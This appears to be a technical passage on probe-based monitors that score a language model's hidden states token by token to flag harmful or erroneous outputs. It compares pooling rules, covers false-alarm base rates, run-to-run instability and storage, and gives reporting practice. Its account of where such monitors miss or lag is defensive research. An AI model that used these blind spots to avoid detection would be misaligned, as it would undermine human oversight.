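| | Token scores | Mean | Maximum | Last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0, 0, 0, 4, 4, 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Response B | 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

One response might refuse a dangerous request and then give the instructions anyway, while another might restate the request and then decline it. The mean score, the maximum score and the highest-scoring three-token window can't distinguish the two. The last score can, but it would miss a harmful passage followed by a polite closing sentence.

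The running mean does take a different path in each response, rising from 0 to 2 in one and falling from 4 to 2 in the other. But it reacts more slowly as the text grows. If the score is 0 for the first 500 tokens and 4 from then on, the running mean needs another 500 tokens to reach 2. A moving average with α = 0.5 reaches 2 at the first token that scores 4.

The running mean has the opposite fault at the start of a text. With pure noise of standard deviation 1 and a threshold of 0.5, it is above the threshold 31 percent of the time at the first token, 2 percent at the sixteenth and almost never at the hundredth. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) shows this pattern with a probe that reads the running mean of the hidden states in reasoning traces, some of which contain a corrupted number. In the examples it plots, clean traces may cross the threshold briefly near the start and then settle below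 it, while traces with an error stay above it once the corrupted number has entered the average. A monitor that acts on the first crossing would stop some clean traces. To avoid this, it could wait for a minimum number of tokens or lower the threshold as the text grows.

The same study reports that mean pooling reached an AUROC of about 0.91 at layer 0, before the network has done much with the context. An average can evidently reveal that the text contains a wrong number even if the model has not detected the mistake. The study uses last-token reading for its main results to avoid spreading the signal over positions.

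### Limits of averaged states

Wang and colleagues also note that a reading averaged over 128 generated tokens takes 128 more sequential steps than a reading of the prompt. This is a serious drawback for a search engine that has to represent millions of documents, but it hardly matters for a monitor, because the model is writing the response anyway.

An averaged vector measures the model's state, but the model can't continue the text from it. Wang and colleagues suspect that such averages lie outside the range of states the model encounters as it generates. The average also lacks the stored keys and values that the continuation depends on.

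A good score on a dataset also doesn't mean that a probe's flag on a single response is reliable. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 90 percent of the harmful ones while flagging 0.1 percent of the rest. If the probe's scores are bell-shaped, its AUROC is about 0.999. Among a million responses, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags about 1,000, so a flagged response has only an 8 percent chance of being harmful. This is another reason to follow the probe with a slower check.

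A probe's verdict can also change between two runs of the same prompt. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes on three open models, then varied the numerical format and how many requests the hardware processed together. At the last prompt token, 0.076 percent of verdicts changed. At generated tokens, 0.12 to 0.15 percent changed if both runs had produced the same text, and 12.9 percent if the texts had diverged. In a common 16-bit format, changing only the number of simultaneous requests caused a quarter of the texts to diverge by token 20. With 32-bit numbers, none diverged. Khatri concludes that the instability is in the probes' input rather than in the probes. Most of the changes did not show up in overall accuracy because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

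### Storing, training and reporting

The most useful things to keep for a later investigation are the exact tokens, including the prompt, and the probe's score at each token. The scores preserve the order and the brief peaks that a single average loses. For 1,000 tokens, they take about 4 kilobytes, while the hidden states of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 components per state would take about 380 megabytes in a 16-bit format. Running the tokens through the model again recovers the states with some rounding errors, which Khatri's results suggest rarely matter to a probe. Khatri had not logged the tokens and had to recover them from the model's stored output scores.

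Storing the states can be worth the disk space while a probe is still being developed. Kramár and colleagues saved the states from their single layer to disk, which let them try many probe designs without running Gemini each time.

A monitor should be trained on positions like those it will read. If it will read unfinished text, its training data should include beginnings as well as whole responses, with a target score for the beginnings. The training data should also include texts as long as the longest in use, or the monitor should use a scoring rule whose response to a brief signal doesn't shrink as the text gets longer, such as taking the score of the highest-scoring short window. Reading only one part of the text is less dependable. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) estimates how uncertain a model's answers are. In that paper, pooling only the reasoning tokens changed results modestly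 and sometimes improved them. Pooling only the answer tokens helped some features based on hidden states but made several based on token probabilities much worse.

A report on such a monitor should give missed cases and false alarms per response, separately for short and long texts. It should also give the number of tokens between the start of a harmful passage and the alarm. Khatri recommends also reporting how many individual verdicts change between runs, the numeric format, and the number of simultaneous requests.

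A test of a probe should include a baseline that ignores the hidden states. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares how well probes and a simple rule based on length find the step where a solution goes wrong. In a pooled comparison of 818 cases, the probes scored between 0.32 and 0.38 and the length rule scored 0.45. No probe from the 20 training runs beat the rule, even though the comparison included solutions from the probes' own training data.
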